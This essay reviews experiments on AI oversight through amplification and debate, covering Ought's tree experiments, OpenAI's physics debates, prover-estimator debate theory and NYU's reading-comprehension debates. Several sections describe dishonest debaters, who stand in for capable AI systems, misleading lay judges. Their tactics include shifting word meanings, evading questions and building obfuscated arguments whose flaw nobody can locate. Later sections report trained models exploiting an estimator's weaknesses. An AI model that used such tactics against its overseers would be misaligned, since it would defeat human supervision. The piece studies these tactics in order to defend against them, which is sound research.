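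The table shows how well the method separated true claims from false ones. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right.

| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th | 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
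| 2 | 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

In the best depth-2 result, the method accepted 11 claims, only one of which was false, for a precision of 0.91. It also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims, which the researchers tolerated because they cared most about not endorsing falsehoods. But they chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data, separately for each depth, by searching for the highest recall that kept precision above 0.8. Other settings did much worse. With the 25th percentile, accuracy was only 0.59, compared with 0.51 for calling all 49 claims false.

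The settings matter so much because the judges disagreed widely about individual steps. The judges also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate for most steps was above 50% even when the claim was false, so simple averaging would have let many false claims through. Taking the 1st percentile comes close to giving every judge a veto. The average depth-2 tree had about 32 judgments, and one very low estimate was usually enough to reject it.

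A system of vetoes is unlikely to work for the large trees that amplification needs. As a rough calculation, suppose that each step of a true argument passes 80% of the time, independently of the others. An argument with four steps then passes 41% of the time, close to the recall Ought observed. With 20 steps, it would pass about 1% of the time. Smaller steps should be easier to judge, but the pass rate per step would have to rise to about 96% to keep recall at 41%.

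The experiment also does not show that dividing the argument helped. Accuracy was 0.65 at depth 1, where each judge sees the whole argument, and 0.69 at depth 2, where the argument is divided. Ought could not say whether the difference was significant. Some depth-2 judges also had more to read, with up to 400 characters of subclaims compared with 200 characters of quotes for a depth-1 judge. The results are better evidence that people can sometimes judge a claim from well-chosen quotes than that a team can do so by dividing the argument.

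The experts were another weakness of the experiment. They were Ought employees who knew its purpose and had instructions to pick claims that suited a depth-2 tree. Ought also noted that untrained experts might argue less well for false claims than for true ones. This would make the method look more reliable than it is, just as unskilled dishonest debaters make debate look safer than it is.

### The people or the splitting?

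Saunders and colleagues looked for the causes of the errors at the setting with the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold. They counted 9 false positives (false claims that the method accepted) and 12 false negatives (true claims that it rejected), although the precision and accuracy they published for this setting imply 8 false positives. A tree could have several causes of error. The last column of the table separates mistakes that more careful people could have avoided from problems with the way the experiment divided the work.

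| Error | Cause | Trees | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | Judges missed that key evidence was absent | 8 | People and splitting |
| False positive | Single steps were too complex | 8 | Splitting |
| False positive | Quotes were ambiguous or figurative | 3 | Splitting |
| False positive | The main claim was not clearly false | 3 | People |
| False positive | The rebuttal quotes were badly chosen | 2 | People |
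| False negative | Evidence was too indirect or ambiguous for a small tree | 6 | Splitting |
| False negative | The truth of the main claim was ambiguous | 5 | People |
| False negative | The tree gave no clear evidence | 3 | People |
| False negative | A claim was ambiguous or badly defined | 3 | People |
| False negative | A subclaim was too specific | 3 | People |

True claims failed mostly because of human mistakes. In 8 of the 12 cases, an error by the expert who built the tree contributed substantially. Of the six trees with indirect evidence, five also had an unclear claim or a badly built argument. The sixth was the only case where the difficulty of fitting the evidence into small pieces was the sole listed cause.

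Indirect evidence is still an obstacle. One reviewer made it clear that a film was good by spending a whole paragraph on how its decent heroine suffers one small humiliation after another until she snaps. No single sentence in that paragraph is strong evidence of the film's quality, so a judge who sees a few short quotes has little basis for a decision.

False claims got through for reasons that had more to do with the design. In five of the nine cases, the only listed causes were a gap in the evidence that judges overlooked, a step that was too complex, or both. The claim about the banned film is typical. A more alert judge might have noticed the gap, but the expert writing the rebuttal could only use quotes from the review, and no quote can show that the reviewer left something out. A sentence in the expert's own words would have been enough, and Ought proposed allowing such rebuttals in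 future while keeping the small pieces.

Quotes and short rebuttals cannot always replace the context of a full text. In one example, a film reviewer mocked some immature people in their twenties as "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", and these quotes were used to support the false claim that the film featured a group of high-school activists. A judge who saw only the quotes would put the probability of the claim above 60%, while someone who had read the whole review would put it below 10%. Clues to the people's ages, such as a college degree, were scattered through a text that could be up to 5,000 characters long, and a rebuttal was limited to 200 characters. More careful judges would not have helped, because the judges' estimates were sensible given what they could see.

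### What does a failing team show?

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth cited the relay runs in an attack on all schemes that divide a problem among many workers with little context. He presented the attack as a deliberately uncharitable rant but defended its main points at length afterwards.

Most of Wentworth's evidence comes from ordinary companies, which would profit from breaking intellectual work into independent jobs but, in his experience, are bad at it. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, yet together they usually produce a worse contract than an owner with legal training would. Wentworth saw the relay runs as confirming what anyone who had worked in a company could have predicted. A participant had told him that players spent their turns catching up, until one ignored the notes and solved the puzzle alone.

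He accepts that some work divides well, as on an assembly line or in a competitive market. But he objects that amplification needs almost every problem to divide well, including every sub-problem further down, and that a single problem that doesn't can spoil the final answer.

He also described how a very large tree could go wrong even if everyone in it means well. Suppose a helper near the bottom ignores the question and sends up a message that is urgent, persuasive and false. The people above pass on whatever seems important. With enough helpers, the messages that reach the top will be the ones people feel most compelled to pass on, whether or not they are true.

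Defenders of amplification replied that much of the waste in organisations comes from people pursuing different interests, a problem that identical copies of a model needn't have. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination trouble in start-ups of about 20 people who shared a goal.

The defenders also argued that if each helper can ask two sub-questions, a hundred rounds of training approximate an organisation of 2^100 helpers, which could use methods no human team has tried. Wentworth thought that size would make the problem worse, since real bureaucracies seem to deteriorate as they grow. He accepted that people can work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy of a model, whereas each new employee has to learn it afresh. But he said that if amplification depends on such procedures, researchers should make testing them on people a high priority.

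A supporter of amplification had predicted the outcome of the relay runs before anyone played. One candidate puzzle asked for the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to form exactly five cubes. The supporter guessed that ten-minute turns would slow the work down by a factor of more than 50, to over 250 hours, and that in practice nobody would solve it. The supporter later said the prospects would have been better with half-hour turns. Since a critic and a supporter both expected failure, the failure is only weak evidence for either view.

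The supporter also explained why Ought took on tasks that it might well fail. It seemed to look for successes that would support a safety case, such as a team solving the hardest exercise in a textbook that none of its members had read. Success would be strong evidence for factored cognition, even though failure might only mean that the team was too small or had too little time. Stuhlmüller described the aims more modestly, saying that the small experiments were meant to get feedback on the set-up, which changed from week to week. He thought it would have been a mistake to stop refining it and scale up.

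These replies largely succeed in defending amplification against the relay runs, because the chains were short, the players untrained and the turns brief. But they also make it hard to see what experiments with human teams could ever show. If failures don't count because the trees were tiny, only a success can be informative, and the trees Ought could build were too small to produce one.

The stronger part of Wentworth's case doesn't depend on Ought's experiments. An engineer who joined the discussion recalled that ten people designing a complex device had to keep explaining things to one another until they all understood much of the whole. The best fix for a problem with a laser might be a different algorithm, which someone who knows only about the laser won't find. The judges who took the activists for schoolchildren were in the same position. Better training and longer turns would help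 with relay's messy notes, but much less with tasks where nobody can tell which facts matter until they have seen most of them. It is still unknown how common such tasks are among the questions people will want AI to answer.

### Crowds and manuals

Researchers divided intellectual work among strangers well before Ought did. *Making Better Use of the Crowd* (2016), a survey of crowdsourcing, lists systems in which crowds caption everyday conversation in real time, help plan conferences, and write and edit text. These systems are encouraging precedents for coordinating people who each do a small part of a task.

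They are less encouraging about splitting new problems. A caption for a few seconds of speech is useful on its own, and the designers of a captioning system can decide in advance how to combine the captions. Relay players had to work out how to divide each puzzle while solving it. An amplification tree has to do the same for every new question, at every level, with helpers who may not know the original question.

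Saunders warned against thinking of the tree as a crowd. He imagined a worker, Bob, hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Bob receives a question, thinks briefly and sends sub-questions to other hired workers. Saunders thought Bob's good intentions and recognisably human reasoning weren't enough to justify trusting the system, because a growing tree of such workers might hand control to an unsafe process, deliberately or by accident.

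In the version he preferred, a team of safety researchers first studies how to split questions and writes a manual. Bob learns the manual and applies it while the team monitors his work. In the extreme case, the team could write down 100 million possible questions, each with its sub-questions and a short program for combining the answers, and would no longer need Bob. Once Bob knows the manual, he is a compact substitute for this table, much as a translator can handle any ten-word sentence although nobody could list them all.

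This idealised worker is very different from the relay players, who had ten minutes and no manual. Ought moved towards Saunders's version in 2019, when it had its own staff design the strategies, but this was only a few months before the last published experiment. A drawback of his version is that if safety depends on the manual, researchers have to foresee the important problems, and part of amplification's appeal was that human judgment would deal with the problems nobody had foreseen. Saunders partly conceded this, but noted that a person with a manual can still understand a question with a typing error, which a table might not recognise.

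In Ought's taxonomy, a worker can send a helper a follow-up message and can also return to an earlier version of the helper, from before the message. This is easy when the helper is a model, but no manual can make a person forget what they have read. The film-review experiment had this problem because it had too few participants, so many of them judged several steps of the same tree. The researchers asked them whether what they had already seen might have influenced them, and discarded the judgments of those who said yes.

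### From human teams to language models

After the film reviews, Ought hoped to move to trees of depth 5 and to claims about whole collections of books. In a later comment on Evans's announcement, Wei Dai asked what had happened to these plans. He did not find the published results very conclusive and could find no further updates.

In 2019, while the human experiments were still running, Ought was training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to split questions such as "Which of the schools that Ernest Rutherford attended was founded last?" into parts. The system looked up the parts on Google, combined the answers and got about 30% of the questions right. On estimation problems, such as the weight of all the world's beards, the model's split matched the human one only 15% of the time.

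The organisation next worked on forecasting and then built Elicit, a research assistant that finds and summarises academic papers. Stuhlmüller called Elicit the natural continuation of the work with human participants. It breaks a scientific question into tasks such as suggesting sub-questions, finding relevant papers, answering a sub-question from an abstract and combining the answers, with language models doing more of the work over time. He said this applied setting had greatly narrowed the gap between the research's assumptions and real use. The pieces still needed checking. At one stage about 10% of the output misrepresented its sources, and one of the remedies he proposed was to split up the checking.

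## OpenAI's physics debates

In the second half of 2019, a small team at OpenAI turned the occasional trial debate into a sustained project. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, calls the expert debaters "stand-ins for highly capable ML systems" and explains the project through a hiring problem. If a layperson hires a physicist and pays according to how good the answers look, the physicist is paid for convincing answers whether or not they are correct. Training a model on laypeople's ratings creates the same problem. The team wanted rules that would let a layperson get correct answers from experts, and hoped to train models under the same rules later.

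### Puzzles for people who are not physicists

As in the earlier trials, an honest debater defended the correct answer and a dishonest one defended a clearly worse answer. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need a careful grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water, which is also the amount it melts into, and the air weighs almost nothing.

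The team had also tried debates about a text that only the debaters could read. It chose physics because the judge must cope with unfamiliar concepts as well as missing facts, which is closer to the position of someone supervising a far more capable system.

The conditions that Irving and Askell had listed made good questions hard to find, but there were other difficulties. A question about slinkies failed because neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a good explanation of the toy's behavior, although videos show it clearly. Other questions turned out to be ambiguous. While building the dishonest case, the team would notice that the "wrong" answer was reasonable on another reading. The team later added a "question-definer", who knew no more physics than the judge and explained the wording of the problem without seeing the debate or the answer.

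Judges hired through the recruitment service Positly were often inattentive, so the team screened them. Candidates had to answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and, to preserve the expertise gap, get at least one easy physics question wrong.

### From statistics to breaking the rules

The team originally planned to test debate statistically. Debaters would take turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and many Mechanical Turk workers would read the transcripts and choose an answer. The team would compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines. In the one that was easier to beat, judges would see only the question. In the harder one, they would also read a single explanation, which might support either the right or the wrong answer, much as in consultancy.

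The workers rushed, so the data were poor. But even very capable and motivated judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, did not reliably find the right answer. The team concluded that the rules were at fault and that measuring precisely how well bad rules worked would waste time.

The team therefore set a target that needed no statistics. Judges should pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the transcript, and the players should feel that the dishonest side was at a fundamental disadvantage. Team members then debated mostly among themselves. When the rules failed, they worked out exactly why, changed the rules and tried again. If a version held up, the team planned to test it with harder questions, more debates and a bounty for anyone who could beat it.

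Researchers can use this method to find a dishonest strategy and learn why it succeeds, but not to estimate how accurate debate is. The rules kept changing, and the players knew the project's purpose and looked for questions that would cause problems, so a count of honest wins would have been weak evidence of accuracy.

A failure found in this way might still come from the particular rules or players rather than from debate itself. The team judged this by whether it could fix the failure. Barnes told Filan that the detailed rules were in some ways "basically totally irrelevant", because they were meant to separate problems that a rule change could fix from those it couldn't.

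### Pinning down an evasive debater

Debate relies on the dispute narrowing until the judge can settle it, but in free-text debates this often didn't happen. In one, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The liar understood the question but asked what "varying" meant and added a question of their own. Judges lost track of which objections each side had answered, and the debaters tended to end up repeating their most persuasive points.

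A dishonest debater could also win by breaking the problem down in an unsuitable way and then making claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters who spent the whole debate attacking this breakdown did worse than those who presented their own case.

Barnes and colleagues responded by dividing the debate into rounds:

1. Both debaters submit an argument at the same time. It consists of two to four claims and has a limit of 250 characters.
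2. Each debater objects to parts of the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to their own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The team let the dishonest debater choose it, to make the test harder.
5. When no challenged objection remains, or the debate reaches its limit on rounds, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

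The judge could assume that one of the two debaters never lied. A single proven lie therefore decided the debate, and the judge could accept any claim on which both sides agreed. This is much easier than comparing two sets of physics arguments. The assumption might be false in training, where both debaters could lie, but the team argued that honesty is still the best strategy if judges prefer it to every dishonest strategy more than half the time. The team was less sure that a model would learn to be honest, because a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives a debater no credit for lying a little less.

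### Two meanings of "the iceberg"

The rounds kept debaters on the subject, but each new round also took a small piece of the argument out of context, and at 250 characters the pieces were rarely precise. Dishonest debaters could exploit this. In one debate, about an iceberg with a large air bubble floating in a full tub, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows.

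To illustrate the trick with invented numbers, suppose the iceberg weighs 900 grams and so displaces 900 millilitres of water. Before the air escapes, 400 millilitres of ice and 500 of air are below the surface. Afterwards, water fills the hole and the ice sinks until 900 millilitres of it are submerged. The displacement of "the iceberg" has risen from 400 to 900 millilitres if the term means only the ice, but it was 900 all along if the term includes the air, so nothing spills.

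The liar has to argue that the displacement increases and that the water therefore spills over. The first step is true only of the ice alone, and the second follows only if the total displacement increases. The liar can say that "the iceberg" meant the ice if the honest debater challenges the first step, or that it meant everything if the honest debater challenges the second. The judge sees only the final round, where the liar's reading sounds reasonable.

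The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably within the character limit. They also couldn't tell judges to rule against anyone who was ambiguous, because honest debaters are ambiguous too. They expected the problem to get worse with concepts less familiar than volume.

Their solution was cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent wrote the disputed words. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument has since come under attack, so it can't choose a meaning to avoid that attack. The question and answer are limited to 200 characters each. The debater can ask the same question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer helps most.

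In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether "displacement" refers to the ice alone or to the ice and the air. There are three possibilities:

- The copies usually say that it means the ice alone. The honest debater then attacks the second step, because more ice under water doesn't imply that the total has increased.
- The copies usually say that it means the ice and the air. The honest debater attacks the first step, because the air escapes rather than sinking lower.
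- The copies refuse to choose. The honest debater rephrases the question and, if that fails, quotes the refusals as proof of evasion.

If the copies contradict one another, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. The team was less confident about refusals to answer. It hoped that a liar too vague to be caught would also be too vague to make a case, but thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still beat the rule.

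Barnes first considered requiring debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need. She told Filan this was hopeless because an opponent can always ask about something that isn't on the list. Saved copies commit a lying debater as such a list would, without anyone having to write it.

Cross-examination also has a large effect in the mathematical version of debate. Irving and colleagues had shown that optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE. According to Barnes and colleagues, optimal play with cross-examination settles every problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to check.

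### How do you cross-examine a person?

Cross-examination relies on saving a copy of the debater, which an experimenter can do with a model but not with a person. The team therefore had to invent games that would give human stand-ins roughly the same incentives.

In good-faith backtracking, a debater who gets an unexpected answer to a cross-examination question can return to the round in which the disputed words first appeared. The opponent commits to one answer, and the two replay the debate from there. If a debate ends without backtracking, each side was able to predict the other's answers, which has the same effect as if both had committed to them at the start. But a losing debater could backtrack forever, so the game depends on both players respecting the spirit of the rules. They also have to tell each other beforehand how they intend to answer.

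The alternative was to debate in teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while the other two debate and write notes on what they mean. If one debater suspects that an opponent has changed the meaning of a word, the opponent's partner comes back, reads the debate and the notes only up to the point where the word appeared, and answers the same question as the opponent. The challenger's partner then reads everything and wins the debate for their team by correctly guessing which of the two answers came from the person who had been out of the room.

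Barnes and colleagues published this game without testing it, and a reader soon found a flaw. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose should issue a challenge whether or not anyone has cheated. Barnes and colleagues published a simpler version at the end of 2020, in which the absent partner answers the cross-examination questions. This gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes.

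Both games also have to make up for a difference in knowledge. The theory assumes that the debaters are copies of one model, so each knows everything the other knows. The honest debater can therefore predict how the liar's copies will answer and decide which step to attack. Two physicists don't share all their knowledge, so backtracking needs a lot of discussion beforehand. But the more the liar reveals in advance, the less the experiment tests whether cross-examination can catch a liar who reveals nothing.

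One person can satisfy the assumption by playing both sides. Barnes did this in at least one debate and ran into a problem that cross-examination couldn't fix.

### Further repairs

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had added more repairs. *Debate update* describes a liar who makes only true claims that together give a false impression. To counter this, they let debaters choose to spend the next round on whether the current round's claims supported the answer at all. Another liar could stall by repeatedly returning to the same pointless question, so debaters had to give up a small part of their score to choose the next subject. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times and recover them by exposing it, while a liar attacking a sound argument keeps losing points because there is no mistake to expose.

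Debates about probabilities needed their own scoring rule. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true, and the honest debater says 98% while the liar says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the liar wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead scored each answer by how strongly the outcome supported it. If the claim is true, the liar's answer does better by a factor of only 1.02, but if it is false, the honest answer does better by a factor of 200, having given that outcome a probability of 2% against the liar's 0.01%. On a logarithmic scale, the honest debater scores higher on average.

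### A flaw that neither debater can find

The debate in which Barnes played both sides was about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that without friction it must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual-motion machine. The dishonest side, however, argued from Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply that the pressure was higher in one pipe, so its water would go farther. Barnes was fairly sure the argument contained a mistake, but as the honest debater she couldn't say where.

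Cross-examination is useless here because the liar doesn't know where the mistake is either. Barnes could have asked the judge to prefer the simpler argument about perpetual motion, but the judge would then have had to compare two large arguments as a whole, which the rounds were meant to avoid.

Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know its conclusion is false, but it has many steps and neither debater can tell which few are wrong. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

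They illustrate the structure with RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. The primes are extremely hard to find, although a quick test shows that the number isn't prime. Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 has any smaller prime factors. The honest debater says that it does, and offers the test with a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says that it has no factor below some size and none above it, so it has none at all. One of these two claims must be false, but a debater who knew which one would be well on the way to finding the factors.

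If the honest debater has to guess which half to challenge, the liar can divide that half again. After ten divisions there are 1,024 small claims, and if only one is false, a debater who guesses every time has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching it. The judge almost always sees a true claim and rules for the liar.

Letting the honest debater say "there is a mistake in there somewhere" doesn't help, because the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof of the test. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, a debater who trusts it and a debater who claims that it contains an error nobody can locate. Every step of the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step of the dishonest one. The judge would need so many spot checks to tell them apart that they might as well check everything.

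Barnes and Christiano don't think that this example would defeat debate. The proof of the test is short, and an honest debater could probably persuade the judge that an error in it would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. They worried more about their physics questions because, as far as they could tell, for every one they could construct a dishonest argument that looked no more suspicious than an honest one.

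Honest arguments in physics can also be long and fragile. The two partial examples that OpenAI published had about 30 steps each, with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters' largest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident, which is a lot to ask of a layperson. In another argument, about three icebergs, the honest debater would probably have lost if one of the steps had gone to the judge.

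An experienced physicist may still sense that something is wrong with an argument. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might find an argument suspicious because reasoning about energy is usually simpler than reasoning about forces, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a normal argument looks like. A debater who has this instinct gets it from solving many problems, and may have no way to justify it to the judge step by step.

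The evidence for this is thin. The team did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws, and Barnes told Filan that the team had "eyeballed" the arguments before moving on. She didn't think other people should necessarily be convinced. The pipe debate shows that an honest player can get stuck this way without anyone planning it, but the claim that a dishonest player can cause this on almost any question rests on the judgement of a few people who knew what they were looking for.

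### Why they expected models to have the same problem

Barnes and Christiano thought the difficulty came from the gap between knowing something and being able to prove it to a layperson, rather than from any weakness of human debaters. Experts are often justified in being 90% sure of an answer, but they are much less often able to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that makes it 90% certain and that a layperson can check step by step. Their concepts let them take shortcuts, and they trust those concepts partly because of long experience.

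A model trained on a lot of data would have its own shortcuts. It might correctly predict that a plan is dangerous but be unable to find the error in a long, human-readable argument that the plan is safe. The earlier mathematical results didn't reveal this problem because they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who can find any flaw. The two researchers concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, people can essentially trust only what the debaters could have written out and checked in full.

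An argument can avoid this problem by being small enough to check or by being robust, meaning that its conclusion is false only if many of its parts are. If at least a third of the parts must be false for the conclusion to be false, checking one part at random has at least a one-in-three chance of exposing a false conclusion. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no justification of either kind. They expected amplification to have a similar problem, because a person could split a question into parts that the model can't answer, and nobody would notice without inspecting the whole tree.

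The OpenAI researchers judged that machine-learning experiments or theory would be a better next step than more debates between people. One reason was that they lacked a way to check what a model has learned from data. Christiano's proposal, imitative generalisation, is to search for written guidance that people find plausible and that also helps them get known examples right. Barnes gave Filan the example of a set of dog photographs in which every husky stands in snow. A standard model might learn that snow means husky, but a person reading the instruction "if there is snow, write husky" would reject it, however well it fitted the photographs. Making this method practical depends on how a neural network represents its knowledge, which human volunteers can't act out.

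Another reason is that a reassuring result with people might be weak evidence about models. Barnes said volunteers might fail to produce obfuscated arguments only because people don't normally think that way, whereas a model trained to win debates could become very good at making them. She still wanted someone to run the experiment, since a clear demonstration with people would give stronger evidence that the problem is real.

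### Prover-estimator debate

Theorists continued to work on the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) describes debates in which an honest debater with limited computing power can always win, even against a liar with exponentially more. But the honest debater has to write out the whole argument in a form a person could check. For a large change to a computer program, this would mean documenting why every part works.

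Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep the short path through the argument without requiring anyone to find the flaw. The two debaters now have different jobs. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and splits the argument for it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely the subclaims are to be true. The debate then proceeds as follows:

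1. Alice states whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives his probabilities for these.
3. The rules compare Bob's earlier probability with what his new ones imply. Alice gains if the two disagree in the direction she predicted and loses if they disagree in the other direction.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim. The possible reward increases with each round.
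5. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. Suppose Alice defends a false answer with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the answer itself no chance, and these figures are consistent. Suppose Alice then picks a subclaim that a person can check immediately and says Bob's 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1, and the tenth time it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is zero, so Bob has defeated an obfuscated argument by being honest about what he doesn't know.

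Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do something similar against any dishonest strategy, using not too much more computation than Alice. But his workload grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per round, because he has to consider every combination of true and false. For n subclaims, it contains a factor of 2^(3n), which is about 33,000 for five subclaims and more than a billion for ten. Alice therefore has to split each claim into only a few parts.

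### What the proof assumes

An honest Alice has to know the correct answer to every subclaim that might come up, and her argument has to be stable. Stability means that if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, for some reasonably small ρ.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. With 1,200 studies, 800 are favourable, and about 200 of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If a random 200 of the 800 are wrong, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong and the majority is lost for certain, so ρ is 4. In a proof with ten steps that all have to be correct, one error at a random step is enough to break the proof. Each step then has only a 10% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 10.

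The difference matters because the minimum reward guaranteed to an honest Alice shrinks as ρ grows. With three levels of subclaims, it is 1/256 when ρ is 4 but only 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. Bob needs more computation to be precise enough to detect such small rewards. The method takes less computation than checking the whole argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims.

If a true answer has only unstable arguments, Alice loses, because the method can't distinguish those arguments from false ones and rejects both. The researchers consider this the safer error and think people should be suspicious anyway of a conclusion that depends on the exact combination of many vague judgements. The paper's first version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who then joined as co-authors found and corrected the error, and the revised version appeared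 in July 2026.

The proof also requires debaters with similar abilities. In a discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that Bob must know what Alice knows, for example because both are the same model and Bob can see Alice's reasoning. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may find arguments that Bob can't handle. The human debaters in 2019 faced a similar requirement in cross-examination, and could meet it only by telling each other their plans.

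Barnes admired the mathematics but thought it should change few minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She didn't think the method solved her original examples. Anyone can keep out obfuscated arguments by rejecting everything that looks like one, but she had wanted a way to accept the honest arguments that look the same. Her 2025 comments concern the earlier definition of stability, but the revised method still rejects unstable honest arguments.

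In the same discussion, she became less sure of what the human debates had shown. She wrote that the honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. For the pipes, this would mean looking for several separate reasons why the water must go equally far, instead of one long chain of reasoning. If she is right, some of the failures came from the debaters' inexperience. Brown-Cohen and Irving list how often such independent evidence is available as an open question.

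An early attempt to train models with the method failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, very small by current standards, debate questions about long texts. They report that the debaters exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play, which they attribute to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach. But their estimator sometimes didn't even produce a valid probability, so the result may be due more to the model's size than to the method.

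### Experiments too weak to find the problem

Theory can't show how often obfuscated arguments occur in practice, and Irving does not think later experiments have either. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving, he wrote that the studies of scalable oversight since 2020 had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". He hoped for more debates with human participants and for sets of questions designed to provoke such arguments.

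Jacob Pfau suggested one in the same discussion. The debaters see a textbook proof that the judge can't see, and they argue about whether it uses a particular theorem. The liar may present a different but valid proof, so the honest debater has to explain why a textbook would be unlikely to prove the result that way. This requires a sense of what is natural in mathematics, the kind of knowledge Barnes thought debate handles badly.

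Even a precisely measured average can hide a dishonest strategy that beats judges nearly every time, as Irving and Askell had worried in 2019. Barnes pointed out that experiments aiming for statistical significance need many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. She argued for well-trained judges who study each debate in depth, and for asking whether they get the right answer "with very high reliability" rather than whether they beat a baseline.

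## The New York University reading-comprehension debates

OpenAI's team, which used physics puzzles, stopped measuring accuracy because its debate rules kept failing. Researchers at New York University resumed measuring it in 2022 and 2023, using short science-fiction stories instead. Anyone can follow such a story, but reading it takes about half an hour, so a debater who has read it knows things the judge doesn't.

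The questions came from QuALITY, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words. In two experiments in 2022, written arguments for competing answers did not help people choose the right one. In a 2023 experiment, people answered more accurately after a debate than after questioning a single expert who might be lying.

### One argument for each answer

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced freelance writers to read the stories and argue for one of two answers to each question. One answer was right, and the other was wrong but had tempted earlier readers. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotes from the story. Because wrong answers are harder to defend, writers earned fifty cents each time a judge chose a wrong answer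 they had defended and ten cents for a right one.

The judges were 194 workers from Mechanical Turk. They had 90 seconds for each question and could look through the whole story. The workers rotated through three versions of the task: the story alone, the story with quotes for both answers, and the story with the quotes and arguments.

Judges were more accurate when they saw the quotes, but adding the arguments didn't improve their accuracy further. For about half of the questions, the wrong answer had appealed both to hurried readers and to people who knew the story. Judges answered 68.0% of these questions correctly with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotes, and 71.7% with the quotes and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

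Many judges probably paid little attention to the arguments. Judges took a median of 54 seconds with the quotes alone and only 57 seconds when they also had two arguments to read. In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or had given up on them after finding them misleading. Workers who said they read the arguments were no more accurate than those who said they ignored them.

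Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the writers worked independently. If an argument was misleading, nobody pointed out to the judge what was wrong with it.

### Adding a rebuttal

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They showed new writers the existing arguments and paid them to write counter-arguments. The judges gave one answer after reading the original arguments and another after reading the counter-arguments. For comparison, the judges also answered questions with the quotes but no arguments.

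The researchers also tried to improve the judging. They tested 32 freelancers, kept the better half and allowed five minutes per judgment instead of 90 seconds. Judges could abstain, and the researchers varied how much this paid. At first, the pay made it worthwhile for judges to answer when they were at least 60% sure. The researchers later raised this threshold to 75% to imitate a situation in which mistakes are more serious. The table shows the judges' answers at the second stage, when those in the argument condition had also read the counter-arguments.

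| Worth answering if | Shown with the story | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure | Quotes | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% sure | Quotes and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% sure | Quotes | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
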